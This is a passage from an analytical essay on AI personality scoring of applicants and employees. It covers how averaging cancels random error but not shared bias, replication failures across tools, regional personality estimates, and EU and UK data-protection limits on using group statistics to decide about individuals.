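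A shared algorithm could still exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think this is unlikely with a decent algorithm, which would take account of new qualifications and recent performance. That answer doesn't suit personality scores, because traits are fairly stable, which is partly why psychologists value them as measurements. An accurate extraversion score would change little from year to year, however much an applicant learned. Creel and Hellman's concern is therefore more serious for personality than for skills.

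Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to shared tools more persuasive. Employers who use different algorithms make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one company overlooks may do well at another. That is a reason to avoid shared tools while the scores are often wrong, but not if they are accurate.

### Recruiters form impressions anyway

The main reply to all these objections is that recruiters already judge personality from CVs and interviews. They don't ask permission or write their impressions down, and nobody checks those impressions. Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen quote a recruiter who thought that a person who spent the day "sitting in the corner" doing design calculations wouldn't fit in well. An applicant rejected because of that remark would never hear of it. A score leaves a record that a court or a regulator can examine, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination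 may be easier to find when everyone uses one algorithm.

This reply is strong against anyone who would ban the software and leave recruiters' habits alone, but it is a weaker defence of the scores. A record protects applicants only if they, or someone acting for them, can see it. A recruiter's impression also usually stays with one employer and can change when she meets the applicant, whereas Humantic AI's stored links remained even when the researchers used a different CV. A recruiter who uses the software still forms an impression, and the score may make her more confident in a judgement she would otherwise have questioned.

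### When the applicant knows, agrees and answers set questions

If an employer tells applicants about the scoring, asks for their agreement, and uses only their answers to fixed questions, the objection to repurposed text no longer applies, provided the vendor deletes the answers afterwards or asks again before reusing them. Applicants are still under pressure to agree, which the employer could reduce by offering an interview with a person instead, at no disadvantage to those who choose it.

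An applicant can contest a score more easily when both sides know which text the software read and a second person can mark the answers. She still can't point to a false statement, though, and the second marker also has to judge her personality.

Telling applicants about a personality test and getting their consent doesn't stop employers from judging them on their disposition. An introvert who knowingly takes the test can still be rejected for being an introvert, and she can agree to the same test at ten companies and fail it at all ten. Employers could let some low scorers through at random, as Creel has suggested for CV screening, or score interview answers for conduct instead of personality.

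## Why group averages are treated differently

Suppose the customer service applicant gets the job and joins a support department of 100 people. After a reorganisation, the company wants to know whether the department has become less agreeable, so it runs everyone's work emails through personality software. Her own score may be badly wrong, but nobody will act on it, and some of her colleagues' scores will be wrong in the opposite direction. Many people who would never let software reject her see little harm in this. However, the accuracy of the average depends on the kind of errors the software makes, and any harm depends on what the company does with the result.

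### What averaging removes

Assume, as before, that text-based scores correlate at .33 with questionnaire scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. One person's text-based score is then typically off by 0.66 points. If the errors are independent, so that knowing the error in her score wouldn't help anyone guess the error in a colleague's, they partly cancel:

typical error of the average = typical error of one score ÷ √(number of people)

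For an average over 100 people, the standard error is 0.66 ÷ √100, or about 0.07 points. Psychometricians therefore accept lower reliability when comparing groups than when making decisions about individuals.

The errors may not be independent, though. Support staff write about complaints all day, and software that treats complaints as a sign of hostility might lower every agreeableness score in the department by 0.3 points. The table compares the two cases.

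| People in the average | Typical error, independent errors only | Typical error with a shared bias of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Averaging over more people reduces random error but not bias. With 1,000 people, the company would have a very precise estimate that was still off by the size of the bias.

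### Errors that a whole group shares

Golbeck's 2016 test of Receptiviti's service, which made large errors on individuals, shows how big a shared bias can be. Among 47 Twitter users, the average openness score was 4.04 by questionnaire and 2.71 by Receptiviti, a gap of 1.33 points. Random errors of 0.66 points per person would put an average of 47 people off by only about 0.10. Among 8,569 Facebook users, the average conscientiousness score was 3.67 by questionnaire and 2.83 by Receptiviti. Random error would account for less than 0.01 points of that 0.84-point gap.

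A company could still compare two departments if the bias were the same in both. Suppose the true averages for conscientiousness are 3.9 in sales and 3.6 in support, and the software scores everyone 0.84 too low. It would report 3.06 and 2.76, and the difference of 0.3 would be correct. Golbeck was referring to this kind of comparison when she suggested that relative scores might still be accurate.

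Her evidence for that was thin, and she called the analysis preliminary. She had four samples, and the three smaller ones together contained only a few hundred people. Four averages per trait give few comparisons, and any two averages will be in the right order half the time by chance. The openness and neuroticism averages in the largest sample also look swapped, which leaves three traits to judge by. The samples also came from different platforms, so a difference between two of them could be due to the people or the platform.

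The comparison fails if the departments write on different platforms, as in Haber's study, or differ in topic or dialect. Comparing the same department at two dates can also fail. If the support department gets an AI writing assistant in March, its average extraversion score may fall in April, because editing by language models made writers look less extraverted in tests by Sourati and colleagues.

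A shared bias can reverse a result. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) studied well-being, not personality, but one of its methods was the LIWC dictionary, which many personality tools also use. The study compared the frequency of LIWC's positive-emotion words in tweets from 1,208 US counties with a large Gallup survey. Life satisfaction tended to be lower in counties where tweets contained more of these words (a correlation of -.21). Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, the correlation between these words and well-being was slightly positive (.04).

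The reversal came mostly from a few common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive-emotion words, and people used them more in poorer counties, often as banter or irony. When Jaidka and colleagues removed three words from the dictionary, its correlation with county happiness went from -.13 to .13. Models that learned from data did much better. The best had correlations of .51 to .64 with the survey's measures of well-being, though the researchers had trained it on county survey results. A company with a call centre in one region and a head office in another could have the same problem with personality words.

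*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that, in general, random error weakens the relationship between two measures, whereas error linked to features of the data can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) tests AI-derived measures of people's jobs against survey answers and, for the same reason, doesn't assume that the two will converge as the sample grows.

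### Correcting the bias, and what it costs

An employer can measure the bias by giving some people a questionnaire. Suppose 50 of 400 support staff answer one, and their questionnaire average is 0.5 points higher than their text-based average. The employer then adds 0.5 to the text-based average for the whole department. Each department needs its own correction, because a single company-wide correction wouldn't remove the differences in bias between departments. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows, for the same problem in experiments with machine-scored essays, that collecting more human scores doesn't reduce this remaining bias. It also notes that providers often update language models without notice, so scores from before and after an update may need separate corrections.

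With the correction, the department's average is typically off by 0.094 points. If the employer had averaged the 50 questionnaires without reading any email, the average would typically have been off by 0.099. Reading 400 people's messages therefore improves the estimate about as much as five extra questionnaires would. At a correlation of .70, the best result so far for any trait, it would improve the estimate as much as almost 40 extra questionnaires. Text-based averages make more sense where nobody can hand out questionnaires, such as for past years or whole populations.

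### Real differences shrink

A weak model also makes groups look more alike than they are. If support staff are half a point more agreeable than sales staff, only about a third of that difference shows up in their writing at a correlation of .33. A calibrated model then shrinks the remaining difference to about a third of its size, because writing is a poor guide to agreeableness. The reported difference is the true difference multiplied by the square of the correlation, which here gives about 0.05 points.

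To have an 80% chance of detecting the true half-point difference, a company would need questionnaires from about 31 people in each department, or text-based scores from about 280. Few companies have many departments with 280 people.

For the same reason, the figure of 0.07 applies only to a group of 100 people whose true average is close to that of the people the model learned from. If a group is unusual, the model pulls every member's score toward the middle. Those errors are all in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them.

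Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found this pattern when they asked GPT-4, by now an old model, to read the posts of each of 125 Facebook users and fill in a 60-item questionnaire as that user would. Its average error for openness was 0.50 points, but the error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. GPT-4 seems to have defaulted to fairly high openness scores. Its average error was only slightly larger, at 0.58, when it had no posts to read. If a department were full of people who prefer routine, its average openness score would be far too high, however many of them the company included.

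### Two studies rerun with a different tool

Researchers who study software developers use text-based personality scores because developers rarely answer questionnaires. Calefato and Lanubile checked whether the conclusions of such studies depend on which tool produces the scores. They repeated two published studies that had used IBM's Personality Insights, with the same methods but with scores from LIWC and Yarkoni's correlations in place of IBM's.

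In the first study, Iyer and colleagues used 501,327 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, to test whether the proposer's personality affects the chance of acceptance. Calefato and Lanubile had to rebuild the data, so they first ran the analysis without any personality scores. The results closely matched the original, so later disagreements probably came from the change of tool. The table shows the odds ratios for the proposer. A ratio above 1 means that people with higher scores had better odds of acceptance.

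| Trait | IBM's service | LIWC |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Extraversion | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| Agreeableness | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 (not significant) | 0.81 |

According to IBM's scores, conscientious developers did better and extraverts worse, but LIWC's scores showed the opposite. All four results were statistically significant. With so much data, even a small bias in a tool can produce a significant result. The study also looked at the personality of the person who decides on a proposal, and at how much it differs from the developer's. Calefato and Lanubile concluded that they could not confirm any of its findings on specific traits. That is slightly too harsh, since openness helped under both tools, as did a larger difference between the two people in conscientiousness or extraversion.

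The second study, which Calefato and Lanubile had written with a colleague, looked at 211 developers at the Apache Software Foundation and asked six questions. Three of the answers stayed the same when LIWC replaced IBM's tool. Developers' personalities did not differ between core and outside contributors, did not change when someone joined the core team, and did not vary with how much code they contributed. The positive findings were not reproduced. IBM's scores had linked openness to becoming a contributor, but LIWC's scores linked no trait to it. LIWC's scores instead linked conscientiousness to the number of accepted contributions, where IBM's had shown no link. The original analysis found three personality types, and the LIWC analysis found two.

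All three surviving results are findings of no difference, which is weak support for the tools because two tools that scored developers at random would usually find no difference either. The reversals are unsurprising, since the same researchers found that neither tool's scores agreed with developers' own questionnaire answers. A company that asked which kind of employee does best could get opposite answers from two vendors.

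### Personality by county

The best case for group averages comes from research that maps personality by region. In *Regional personality assessment through social media language*, Giorgi, Le Nguyen and colleagues (2021) estimated the average personality of 2,041 US counties from 1.5 billion tweets by 6,064,267 people. Their model was trained on more than 66,000 Facebook users, and its estimates correlated with individuals' questionnaire scores at .38 to .46. Before applying it to the counties, they corrected for words whose meaning differs by place or platform. For instance, "new" appears unusually often around New York City, so they replaced its frequency there with the national average.

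The county averages had a reliability of .98 or .99 for every trait, so averaging had removed almost all random error. But their correlations with questionnaire averages for the same counties were .61 for openness, .40 for emotional stability, .12 for extraversion, .06 for conscientiousness and -.16 for agreeableness. The negative correlation means that, for agreeableness, the method tended slightly to rank counties in the opposite order from the questionnaires.

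These figures include counties with as few as 100 Twitter users and 100 questionnaires. The correlations stabilized once each county had about 1,000 of both, and the correlation for agreeableness became positive. State averages did better still, with correlations of .77 for openness and .69 for emotional stability in one comparison, though only .13 for agreeableness. Openness and emotional stability therefore have reasonable support as regional measures, but for groups larger than most departments.

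The questionnaires may themselves be wrong about conscientiousness. People judge themselves against their neighbours, so someone in a very orderly town may rate herself as average. In averages of self-reports, more conscientious states are, oddly, poorer and have more deaths from heart disease. Counties with higher text-based estimates of conscientiousness had lower death rates and more graduates, as studies of individuals would suggest. Giorgi and colleagues take this as a point in favour of their method.

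Another possible explanation is that the model is partly detecting education. Four of the five text-based traits rose with the share of residents who have a degree, even after the researchers allowed for income, and the associations were strong for three of them (.59 to .63). A company that compared its engineers with its warehouse staff would also have difficulty separating personality from education.

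According to the World Happiness Report (2023), researchers first pooled random samples of tweets and later switched to summarising each person's tweets before averaging over people. Employers could copy this improvement when analysing emails, so that one employee who sends 200 a day doesn't dominate the department's result.

### What the law asks of an average

European data protection law is more lenient about statistics than about decisions on individuals. Under the GDPR, an organisation that holds personal data for another purpose may generally reuse it for statistics if it has safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The Regulation's introduction adds that the result must be aggregate data, and that nobody may use it, or the personal data behind it, to support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar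 condition.

The company could therefore report an average for the support department but not use it in deciding about the new employee. It would still need a legal ground for reading her emails and would have to tell her that it was reading them. Lawyers could also dispute whether a company's analysis of its own staff counts as statistics in this sense.

When US federal agencies collect data for statistics under a promise of confidentiality, a 2002 law bars them from using it in ways that affect the rights or benefits of an identifiable person. No general federal law applies that rule to private employers, so their employees usually have only the company's promise.

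If group averages have no consequences for any named person, most of the ethical objections to scoring applicants no longer apply, because nobody loses a job because of their personality or needs to contest a score. Employees can still object to the company reading their messages, which it does whether it reports a group average or individual scores.

Employers that survey staff commonly hide results for groups smaller than five or ten to protect individual scores, but a reader may still be able to work out a score by comparing averages before and after someone leaves. Suppose a team of ten has an average agreeableness of 55, one person leaves, and the average of the remaining nine is 57. The ten scores add up to 550 and the remaining nine to 513, so the person who left had a score of 37. Rounding the averages, or reporting them only once a year, makes this calculation much harder.

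A safer method calculates the group average without scoring individuals. A linear model multiplies word frequencies by fixed weights and adds up the results. Giorgi and colleagues point out that, with such a model, averaging everyone's word frequencies and scoring that average gives the same answer as scoring each person and averaging the scores. Humantic AI's workforce product also offered individual assessments, but a company that wanted only the average could avoid creating them. *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026) describes a similar method for questionnaires, which estimates a group's average directly from people's answers without scoring each person. This also avoids some of the distortion that individual scores introduce.

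### How an average becomes a decision about a person

The distinction between groups and individuals fails first for small teams. Random error alone typically puts the average for a team of five off by 0.30 points and the difference between two such teams off by 0.42, which is probably larger than most real differences between them. A manager who sees that a team of five is low on agreeableness will also think of particular people. Germany's Federal Labour Court has similarly held that software that monitors a group can count as monitoring its members if the group is small enough for the pressure to reach each of them.

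A dashboard that reports group averages can easily be changed to show individual scores if the software stores them, and a manager worried about a low average has a reason to ask for that change. Microsoft's Productivity Score, which measured how staff used email, meetings and shared documents, at first showed managers figures for named employees. After privacy campaigners objected in late 2020, Microsoft removed the names and kept the totals for the organisation. Public pressure worked there because outsiders could see the product, but few outsiders would see a dashboard that a company built for itself.

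Researchers with good intentions can also move from group averages to proposals for judging individuals. Calefato and Lanubile promised the developers who answered their questionnaire that they would publish only aggregate results. Later in the paper, they suggest that software could use personality profiles to recommend mentors for newcomers or to assign code reviews to conscientious developers. This wouldn't break the promise, because the software would score other people. But never giving a developer reviews because of a low score is a decision about an individual. The EU's AI Act treats software that allocates tasks by personal traits as high-risk, so from December 2027 such a tool would need the same safeguards as one that screens applicants.

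A decision based on group averages can harm individuals even if nobody looks at an individual score. Suppose a company has to close one of two sites and picks the one with the lower average conscientiousness. If the averages are exactly right and differ by 0.2 points, about 39 of every 100 people at the closed site would be more conscientious than the average person at the other, and they would lose their jobs because of their colleagues' scores. If the lower average came from a dialect or from the kind of documents the site produces, everyone there would lose their jobs because of how the software scores text. Each dismissal would be a decision about a particular person, which the European condition on statistics rules out, even if the company called it a decision about a site.

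Hiring templates are the most common way that group averages end up being used to judge individuals. An employer scores its best salespeople, averages the results, and looks for applicants who match. Crystal's ideal profiles and pymetrics' models of current employees work in similar ways. The average for a large sales team may be fairly accurate, but it is little help in predicting who will sell well. Extraversion correlates at about .11 with job performance, so the top fifth of performers would average only about 0.13 points above everyone else on a scale from 1 to 5. Shrinkage at a correlation of .33 would reduce the difference in text-based scores to about 0.01. Any larger gap between the template and other people probably reflects how salespeople write.

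Even an accurate group average would be a poor guide to individual members. In the study by Giorgi and colleagues, the county where people lived accounted for only 2% to 6% of the differences between individuals' scores, so people in the same county varied almost as much as people across the whole country. An employer who rejected applicants for not resembling the average salesperson would turn away many who are similar to people already working in sales. The employer would also have to score each applicant to make the comparison, and each score would have the same 95% range of about ±1.3 points as before.
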